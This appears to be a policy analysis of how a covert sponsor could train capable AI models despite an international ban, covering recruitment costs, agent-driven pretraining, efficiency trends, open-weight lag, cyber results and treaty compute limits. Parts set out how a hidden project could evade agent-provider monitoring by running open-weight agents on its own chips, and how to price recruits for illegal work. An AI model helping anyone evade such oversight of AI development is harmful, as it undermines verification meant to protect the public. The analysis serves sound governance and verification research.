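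People in the industry call such a deal an "acqui-hire". An acqui-hire was also one of the options in Nvidia's early talks with Reflection in October 2026, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). Inflection failed more as a business than as a research project. A covert sponsor might not need customers, but its researchers could also leave for a better offer.

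| Sponsor | Money | Staff | Time to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | $12 billion raised in 2024 | 12 founders, later well over 1,000 | 19 months to Grok 3 | Top of a user ranking in 2025, second tier in 2026 |
| Meta after Llama 4 | $14.3 billion for the Scale stake, plus pay and data centers | Thousands already employed, plus new hires | 10 months to Muse Spark, 16 to Muse Wonder | Two points behind the index leader |
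| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion raised | 60, later about 320 | 31 months to Beam, or 12 from the new plan | 28 points behind the index leader |
| Inflection AI | $1.3 billion raised in 2023 | About 70 | About two years to Inflection-2.5 | Close to GPT-4 |

None of these sponsors got a competitive model in under ten months, and the fastest sponsor was rebuilding an existing lab. A sponsor that started from nothing after an agreement took effect would probably need more than a year.

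### Salaries are a small part of the budget

Epoch AI has broken down spending at three AI companies. Compute here includes serving customers as well as research.

| Company and period | Total expenses | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 70% | Up to 30%, with other costs |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 57% | 15% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 62% | 23% |

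The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain. The two Chinese companies spent about $165,000 per employee a year on staff. Doubling everyone's pay would have raised their total expenses by only 15% and 23%. A sponsor that can afford the chips for a large programme can therefore outbid most employers for people.

A sponsor may even save money by paying a small team very well. The coding startup Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. It then trained a stronger model for about $4 million and estimates that reaching the same level with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million. The comparison measures how well the models predict text, including private code, so the saving may be smaller for other abilities. But if a team of 20 could save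 $96 million on one run, a sponsor could pay each member almost $5 million and still break even.

The difficulty is knowing whom to pay. A sponsor without experts of its own can't easily tell a researcher who found a good training recipe from one who only worked at the same lab.

### How far the Aum Shinrikyo comparison goes

People who doubt that a rich outsider can buy a difficult technology often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, and estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $1 billion. Its recruits included scientists from good universities.

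The biological programme killed nobody, despite several attempted attacks. The chemical programme got further, but the sect's large sarin factory never worked as planned. Attacks with smaller batches killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands. The sect had intended far larger attacks. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, blamed much of the failure on a lack of tacit knowledge, and on a hierarchy that made it easy to start projects but hard to judge them honestly.

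AI training depends less on tacit knowledge of this kind. A new team can download code that already works, while a written laboratory method still depends heavily on the skill of the person following it. Feedback is also faster. An engineer can see within hours that the loss has stopped falling, and a useful test on a small model costs a few hundred dollars. Aum's scientists also had no equivalent of AI assistants, which can explain an error or search a log. Arcee learned large-scale pretraining in about six months, and Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with one full-time employee.

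Still, Meta had all these advantages, and years of practice, when it produced Llama 4. A falling loss shows that pretraining is working, but not that the team chose a good recipe or that the finished model will be useful. A secret AI project could also have Aum's problem with honest judgement. If the sponsor wants good news and no outsider can test the model, the staff may report scores that mean little. Aum's history is therefore a better warning about management than about technical difficulty.

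### What different sponsors can offer

A company can offer recruits the most, including ordinary contracts, experienced colleagues and a normal career path. Some employees might believe the work was lawful. But a company also has lawyers and auditors, it has a legitimate business to lose, and any employee who discovers the truth could report it.

A wealthy individual can decide faster and needs nobody's approval. Liang Wenfeng financed DeepSeek with his hedge fund's money, and Musk's fortune and reputation helped xAI raise billions. Some researchers might also join because they share the sponsor's cause. Matching Meta's pay is harder, because its largest packages included shares that employees could eventually sell. Shares in a secret project have no buyers, so the sponsor would have to pay mostly in cash.

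A criminal group has the least to offer recruits, even if it has plenty of cash. A recruit can't enforce a contract with it, put the job on a résumé or safely resign. Threats might keep people working, but they are a poor way to get careful research and honest reports of failure. Such a group is more likely to adapt an open-weight model than to pretrain its own, because adapting one takes fewer specialists.

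### How illegality changes the price

Whether or not anyone notices the recruiting, breaking the law makes skilled people more expensive. A rough formula for the lowest pay a recruit would accept is:

minimum pay = pay in the best legal job + yearly chance of prosecution × cost of prosecution to the recruit

Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year legally, would lose $10 million in earnings and freedom if convicted, and sees a 20% chance of that each year:

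$1 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $3 million

Fifty such people would cost $150 million a year. Chip time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, at $2 per GPU-hour on H100s. Pay would be about half of the combined cost, well above its share at MiniMax or Z.ai. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would be more than 90%. As models become cheaper to train, paying staff for the risk they take becomes a larger part of the cost of a covert effort.

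An agreement could also lower the pay needed to recruit a researcher. If it closed the frontier labs' training programmes, thousands of specialists would lose their best legal jobs. Suppose the same researcher could now earn only $300,000 legally and had $3 million to lose. The minimum offer needed would fall to $900,000, less than the researcher earned legally before the ban. Governments could counter this by funding permitted research to keep these people employed.

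Many people would not risk prison for any amount of money, though the formula treats that risk as something higher pay can offset. Those who would accept would include people who believe in the project, underestimate the risk or have few other options. A sponsor might find 50 willing recruits and still lack anyone who has managed a large training run.

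## How much of the work can AI agents take over?

If AI agents do most of the work, a sponsor may not need to recruit 50 people. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to do next. In October 2026, the San Francisco startup Mirendil reported that one researcher, working with agents, had pretrained a competitive coding model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of compute (Mirendil, 2026).

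### One researcher and an empty repository

Mirendil described the project in *Pretraining at Scale Without a Pretraining Team*. The model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that Mirendil made the job harder by having the researcher and the agents start without any code and not letting them use an existing pretraining framework. They built on general libraries and used some popular open-source projects as examples. All the training data was public, including code from GitHub, web pages and open datasets. Mirendil bought no data and used no distillation or synthetic text.

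A team in a hurry could skip much of this work by downloading a framework. But even under Mirendil's rules, the agents benefited a lot from earlier work. Language models are trained on large amounts of public code, which would have included the standard ways to split a model across chips or save a checkpoint.

The researcher decided which ideas to try, judged which results to trust and stepped in where necessary. The agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and traced the errors to build the training infrastructure, the data pipeline, the model's architecture and the training algorithm. 智东西's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026) also lists choosing algorithms among the agents' jobs, so they evidently made many smaller decisions within the direction the researcher had set. Mirendil attributes the model's efficiency to a better architecture, careful tuning of the data mixture and faster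 low-level code for the chips, the last of which took specialists at DeepSeek.

Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, but this percentage is a poor guide to how many people a project needs, because it doesn't measure the work of deciding what to build. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, as 字母榜 notes, and Anthropic still employed thousands of technical staff.

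Another project gives a better idea of how much supervision agents need. Resolution, an alignment research organization, had agents translate a famous 1964 result in geometry into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026), the agents produced roughly 600,000 lines in a week, and a researcher intervened about 30 times. At that rate, Mirendil's researcher would have intervened about 450 times in three and a half months. The true number may be higher, because no program can check a training recipe the way Lean checks a proof. One expert could do that much supervising, but only as a full-time job.

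### What a loss of 0.222 measures

Mirendil's $10 million limit covers the agents' own usage, data processing, small experiments and the final run. Spending all of it on H100s at $2 per GPU-hour would have bought 5 million GPU-hours, enough for about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So the final run was probably no larger than Ricursive's or DeepSeek-V3's, and less than a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

To test the model, Mirendil measured how well it predicts code in seven outside repositories that appeared after its training, so it could not have memorized them. At each point in a file, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

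bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of those probabilities) ÷ number of bytes in the text

A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes makes it comparable between models that split text into different tokens. With a loss of 0.222, a program could use Mirendil-Base to compress 1,000 bytes of code into about 28 bytes. With Kimi K3, the best model in the comparison, it would need about 24.

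| Model | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | Post-trained |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | Base |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | Post-trained |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | Base |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | Base |

Post-training usually makes a model somewhat worse at plain prediction. Moonshot's lead is therefore probably larger than the table shows, as 字母榜 points out, and the base model behind GLM-5.3 may be closer to Mirendil's than it appears. The comparison with DeepSeek's and Nvidia's base models is fairer, although only Mirendil-Base specializes in code.

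Small improvements in this score can take a lot more compute. Magic tested a series of models on its own collection of private code, each trained with about ten times as much compute as the one before. The loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then to 0.202 and 0.194. The first two steps cut the loss by 9% to 10%, and the last by only 4%. Kimi K3's loss is 13% below Mirendil-Base's, so Mirendil might need well over ten times the compute to catch up without changing its training recipe. This estimate is rough because Magic and Mirendil tested on different code.

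The test also doesn't show whether Mirendil-Base can write a program that works. Much of any code file is repetitive, so a model can improve its score by getting better at predicting brackets and common names. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) notes that the test doesn't show whether the model can fix software either, which would need a separate evaluation.

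Mirendil is training two larger models: Large, with 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters, and XL, with 2 trillion to 10 trillion. In October, Large was about 80% through its training and XL about 19%, and XL had nearly reached Large's score. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that both were improving as the company expected for their size. In mid-November, 智东西 still gave almost the same progress figures, and the company's funding announcement that month included no results for either model. The claim that one person can direct a run at the largest scale is therefore based on two models that have not finished training.

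### The company around the researcher

The researcher started with an empty repository, but had colleagues at Mirendil who knew how a leading lab trains models and manages agents. The company had about 20 employees in October, from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, had co-led a team at Anthropic trying to build an AI scientist. Another founder, Harsh Mehta, had set up the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated AI research. Both left Anthropic in December 2025. If the Mirendil-Base project ended shortly before its announcement, it began more than six months after they left.

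The researcher also had plenty of computing power. In August Mirendil signed a contract with Google Cloud worth more than $100 million. Investors put $200 million into the company in June and another $1 billion in November, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. The $10 million figure covers only compute, not the researcher's salary or any time the colleagues gave. Mirendil also has a commercial interest in the story of one person replacing a pretraining team, because it helps advertise Lor, the company's platform for running hundreds of agents at once for days at a time.

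Marin had already managed a large run with one full-time employee, so Mirendil's result is impressive more for how much engineering agents did in a short time than for its small staff. At Arcee, 13 people did similar work.

Pretraining is also only part of the job. After releasing Mirendil-Base, Mirendil post-trained it into Fern, a model for coding and research. Fern can take in up to 10 million tokens, enough for several days of an agent's work, and Mirendil intends it for tasks such as reading training logs and checking pretraining data. A model that accepts this much text may still miss the important parts. Mirendil credits the base model to one researcher but describes the post-training as the company's work, and an outside firm, Baseten, supports some of the company's reinforcement learning. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about pretraining a coding model than about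 making a general assistant.

Agents are getting better at post-training, though. PostTrainBench measures how much an agent can improve another model without human help. Import AI reported in March 2026 that scores had risen from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 within about six months. Both models are now several versions old.

In a more recent example from Lor, 102 agents built training environments from 100 proposed changes to PyTorch, taking eight minutes each on average, or less than 14 hours of agent time in total. Vendors charge $200 to $2,000 a task for this kind of work. But very few of the changes collected for SWE-bench became usable tasks, so the saving depends on how many of the agents' environments pass careful checking.

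### Can agents supply the judgement too?

Mirendil argues that the bottleneck has moved from people to compute, data and the judgement of whoever directs the agents. If agents could also supply that judgement, even a sponsor without an expert might be able to train a strong model.

Agents probably do best where they can measure success. Pretraining suits them unusually well because every experiment produces a loss value, and an agent can keep trying changes until the loss falls. It is much harder to decide which abilities matter, whether a grader rewards the right thing, or whether a finished model is useful. These questions come up most often in post-training. A sponsor who can't judge the work could ask another agent to check it, but that agent might miss the same mistakes.

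Agents still need guidance even when they have a clear number to improve. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a very small language model (124 million parameters) in fewer steps. Each run lasted several days on eight H200s. The best result, from Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from nearly 3,300 to 2,726. In such experiments, Prime Intellect found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept asking for a person's input despite instructions to work alone. The agents' recipes had also accumulated components that made training worse, and removing them in one thorough round saved about 20 steps.

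Code that is almost right is another risk. In ProgramBench, agents have to reproduce a program's behavior from the compiled program and its documentation. EconoTimes reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests on 70.5% of the tasks but fully solved only 18.5%. Much software still works with a small bug, but a small bug in pretraining code can waste weeks of computing unnoticed. Agents may find such bugs faster than people, but someone has to notice that something looks wrong.

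Agents can probably replace most of the engineers on a pretraining project, but not yet the last expert. Relying on one person is risky. Marin's largest run started on time even though its founder had been ill, but a project with only one researcher would have had to wait or trust the agents.

### What the agents' providers can see

A covert effort with agents like Mirendil's might need only one or two people who understand the whole project, so fewer people could report it. But the effort would then depend on the companies that develop the strongest agents, because those agents run on the companies' computers, where the companies can monitor the work or refuse it.

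An agent provider can see more of a team's work than a cloud provider, which usually can't read its customers' code. The agents' requests contain the team's code, error messages and training logs, which can show what the team is building, how large the model is and how well the training is going.

The amount of traffic is also large. Resolution's week of work took about 100 billion input tokens and 300 million output tokens, and cost an estimated $135,000. That is more than 60 times as much text as in the DeepSeek distillation campaign that Anthropic reported in February, if each exchange in that campaign averaged 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes. Much of Resolution's text was probably the same files read repeatedly. A pretraining project that lasts months could easily use more.

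However, many lawful companies have agents working on machine-learning code around the clock, so heavy use isn't suspicious in itself. Some business contracts also limit what a provider may store or read. A provider would need a way to tell permitted projects from forbidden ones. If an agreement required licences for large training runs, the provider could ask for one when its systems recognized pretraining work on thousands of chips, and refuse to continue without it. Inspectors would need only a few companies to cooperate, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI supply the closed models that Lor supports.

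A refusal would probably delay a project rather than end it. Blocked customers can try another provider, and distillation from Claude grew about tenfold after Anthropic first exposed it. Alerting inspectors would be more useful than closing the account, especially if the provider also knew who had paid.

### How far open-weight agents lag

None of this works against a team that runs its agents on open-weight models and its own chips. Lor already supports Kimi and DeepSeek models, so the software for managing such agents exists. The agents would also use little of a training cluster. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro fills the memory of 20 H100s, about 1% of the number of chips used to train V3. Hundreds of busy agents would need more than one copy of the model, but still only a small share of the cluster.

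The remaining obstacle is the quality of open-weight agents, and there is little direct evidence about it. Nobody appears to have published a pretraining project of Mirendil's size that relied only on such agents. General tests suggest that open-weight models are moderately behind. In October 2026, the best open-weight model scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best models.

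PostTrainBench gives a rough idea of how much such a lag would hurt performance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about six months older. An agent that trails by six months might do less than half as well, though it could still help a small team. Open-weight models may also trail by more in research judgement than they do on general tests, because their developers tend to optimize for well-known benchmarks. Small differences between agents matter more on long projects. An agent that goes wrong twice as often needs twice as much attention, which a researcher working alone has little time to give.

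Providers' monitoring would become less useful to inspectors as open-weight agents improve. Mirendil's researcher finished by October 2026 with the agents then available. If open-weight agents lag by about six months, ones of similar ability could arrive in the first half of 2027. An agreement could stop developers from releasing stronger ones, but it couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded. Monitoring would then matter mainly for projects that needed better agents than the last open release.

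## If small teams trail the frontier, how dangerous can their models still be?

Whether a six-month lag in open-weight agents, or a year's lag in a small team's models, is reassuring depends on what those models are compared with.

One way to judge the danger is to compare a team's model with the best models available at the time. By this standard, a team that is always a year behind is close to harmless, because companies and governments always have stronger models and can use them to find and fix the weaknesses that the team's model might exploit.

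The other standard is a fixed capability threshold, a level of ability that counts as dangerous however capable the leading models are, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the leading labs cross the threshold in January 2027, a team that trails them by a year crosses it in January 2028, probably for much less money.

### Why access widens while the frontier advances

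Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this process. It links an AI model's performance *p* to the money *i* that a developer spends on training compute:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The inner function, fₕ, converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, fₐ, converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. These improvements lower the cost of reaching a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raise the performance that a given sum can buy, which they call the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

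Suppose three developers have large, medium and small budgets, and none can yet build a model with some dangerous ability. After one round of improvements, the developer with the largest budget can. After a second round, the one with the medium budget can too, and after a third, so can the one with the smallest. By then the richest developer has moved well beyond that ability, but all three can build a model that has it, even though the gap between them may never have closed.

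The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. In practice, the leaders spend more each year and keep some methods secret, which extends their lead and slows the spread of abilities. Open releases and stolen weights have the opposite effect, because they let groups get a finished model they could never afford to train.

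The leaders' advantage can also disappear. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left even the best developer little room to improve. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, followers' models will eventually do it about as well as the leaders' models.

### When stronger models protect against weaker ones

Pilz and colleagues see the leaders' head start as a chance to prepare. A developer with the best model can look for software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and because it has more chips, it can run more copies of its model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the strongest closed models.

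This defence requires the leaders to notice the danger first, and some abilities are discovered only after a model's release. Someone then has to develop a remedy, and the people at risk have to adopt it before the followers catch up. Software should be one of the easier cases, since one patch can protect millions of machines. But *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so attackers could use them to find flaws that users' browsers still had.

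People disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can stop millions of attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

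In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites reports that a wave of critical software flaws in October 2026 strained emergency responders, but sees the extra people and money going into repairs as a sign that the system was working. Lambert also expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

Biology may be much harder to defend. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. In a field like this, the leaders' better models offer little protection once a follower's model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

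An agreement that stopped frontier training would also weaken the moving-frontier argument. The best lawful models would stop improving, while a covert team could still benefit from better methods. With a tenth of the compute used to train those models, the team could match them once its methods became ten times as efficient. Defenders would keep their existing models and have far more chips to run them on, but their lead in quality would shrink.

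### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results from 179 models to place them all on one capability scale. They assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

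e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If that rate continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take:

10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years

The two-year figure is slightly less than the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3 and slightly more than that of Marin's largest model, which ten full-time staff trained. At $2 per GPU-hour on H100s, the cost of chip time would fall from about $140 million to $23 million after one year and $4 million after two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, which would lower the two-year cost further, to about $2.3 million.

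The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because the estimate of *k* rests on only 12 models from three generations of Llama. One generation alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, and another implies a twentyfold gain. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from no gain to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, they found a ninefold gain. An older estimate, still common in policy work, is threefold.

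| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 1.2 years |

Unless efficiency stops improving, the assumed rate affects when a small team could afford the capability, but not whether it eventually could. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test. A small team might fall behind the trend because the best methods are often secret, or beat it by distilling a stronger model, since the estimate excludes distilled models.

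### Would the gains continue under a research ban?

All these rates come from a period when researchers could freely look for better methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict this research as well as large training runs. It argues that a limit on compute alone would fail. Even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, home computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. A single discovery could also bring that point years closer. By one estimate, the transformer design cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of normal progress. An approach other than today's neural networks might also need far fewer chips.

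To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Developers of medium-sized models would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research.

Such a ban would probably slow progress without stopping it, though nobody has measured by how much. It would end most publication and break up the largest research teams. But many past innovations took little computing to discover, and a covert team could still combine published ideas or use what its members had learned at former employers.

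If efficiency gains slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the compute needed for a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than eight years to fall to the scale of DeepSeek-V3, compared with about two at the sixfold rate. That would be enough for a pause of a few years. But Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades, and over 20 years even 1.5-fold annual gains multiply to more than 3,000-fold.

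### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are the best evidence of what a lag means in practice. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on one index. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

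How far open models lag the frontier depends on the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. In May, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the lag on Epoch AI's general index had averaged four months since January.

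Open models have been further behind at hacking. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) based its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. None of these comparisons includes the leading labs' unreleased models. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the range for the actual lag.

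A small team training its own model would usually be further behind. Marin's Snowball, for example, trailed even the best open models of its size by about a year.

### What a model three months behind can do

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how capable a trailing model can be. Before release, Moonshot tested whether it could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and it succeeded if it made the program run code of its choosing. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of the tasks, with three attempts at each and the software's usual protections switched on.

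Moonshot got this result after deliberately removing security-related material from two stages of training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so removing it lowered the score by less than ten points. Much of the skill evidently came from ordinary programming training, which is hard to remove without making the model worse at legitimate work.

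The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. A group with a strong base model could therefore cross a dangerous threshold without pretraining a model itself, though it would still need a lot of compute and many training tasks.

The flaws behind the 81% figure were already public, and the hint saved the model some of the search, so the figure doesn't mean the model could break into four fifths of the world's computers. A real attack also takes many steps. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps, even though nobody was defending the network. In a joint British and American evaluation covered by The Decoder, the earlier Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at hacking but better than GLM-5.2,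 and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Moonshot doesn't want open models to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it defends releasing K3.1 Pro by arguing that the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That may be true, but it only shows that stronger models exist. Criminals who couldn't get past a closed model's safeguards now have a capable model that no company can monitor or withdraw. Restraint by one developer also achieves little on its own, since DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% in Moonshot's test.

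### Why fixed compute limits loosen

Most rules use training compute as a stand-in for ability, because nobody can measure an unfinished model's dangers directly.

| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission and manage serious risks |
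| Draft treaty, new models | 10²⁴ | Training is illegal |
| Draft treaty, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Training is illegal |
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | Training needs approval and supervision |

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets much lower limits than the two laws because they want to stop development, while the laws regulate companies that develop models openly. The treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, Arcee's Trinity Large and Marin's largest model. None of these reached even the EU's limit, and Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below California's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty would also have banned Cursor's Composer 2, because its training used far more compute than the treaty's separate limit on additional training of existing models.

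A fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could stay just under 10²⁵ FLOP and, after two years, build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The limit for new models in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two to keep the ban equally strict. After three years, it would be below the treaty's initial threshold for monitoring. The proposal allows regulators to lower the limits, but each cut brings more universities and ordinary businesses under supervision.

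The treaty also bans clusters larger than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 500 times as many. Efficiency gains would close that gap in about three and a half years at sixfold a year, or a little under six years at threefold. These are long extrapolations, but they show why Scher and colleagues consider the restrictions on research essential.

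Some specialized models may need little compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins. They warn that biological tools of this kind could help someone design a weapon. A compute limit suits general-purpose models much better than specialized ones.

### When nobody needs to train

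For many dangerous uses, a group can download a model instead of training one. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a team with a thirtieth of the leaders' compute would need almost two years to match today's leading models. If recent lags continue, an open-weight model with similar scores will be available for free within three to ten months, so a criminal group that wants help with hacking would do better to wait for it.

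It would also need much less hardware. At one byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's roughly 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of only 35 H100s. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less before.

A group gains from training a model in secret only if it needs an ability that no available model has or can be adapted to have. While developers keep releasing strong open models, that advantage is usually short-lived. An agreement that ended such releases would make secret training more valuable, because the available models would stop improving.

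AISI points out that people could still run those models on private machines with the safeguards removed. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control the use of models as well as their training, and they would have to find far smaller clusters.

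## Would recruiting and keeping the team give a secret effort away?

Even if secret training needs fewer chips each year, a sponsor still has to find skilled people, persuade them to join and keep them quiet, probably for more than a year. Each of these steps can leave traces.

### How many people could do the work

Scher and colleagues estimated the size of the talent pool by adding up the people credited with six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They raised the total of 2,708 to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists, such as Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 estimate may now be too low, since Anthropic alone has roughly 3,000 technical staff, though many of them don't train models.

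Far fewer people could lead such a project. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. At the other extreme, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher later considered tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter.

Fifty recruits would be a third of Luan's group of 150, 1% of a pool of 5,000 and 0.1% of a pool of 50,000. A government could know 150 people by name, but it would need a registry to follow 50,000, and most of the people in it would never have worked on a frontier model.

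A ban would also deter many people. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the number of people fell in proportion, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 would carry on, some of them presumably for governments. That would still be enough for one or more small teams.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders already track where well-known researchers work. FutureSearch counts the former senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at new AI companies, using sources such as personal web pages and company announcements. It confirmed two at Safe Superintelligence, four at Discovery Loop and between five and nine at Thinking Machines Lab. FutureSearch couldn't settle on an exact number for Thinking Machines, even though these companies are not hiding their founders. It also provides little information about junior staff.

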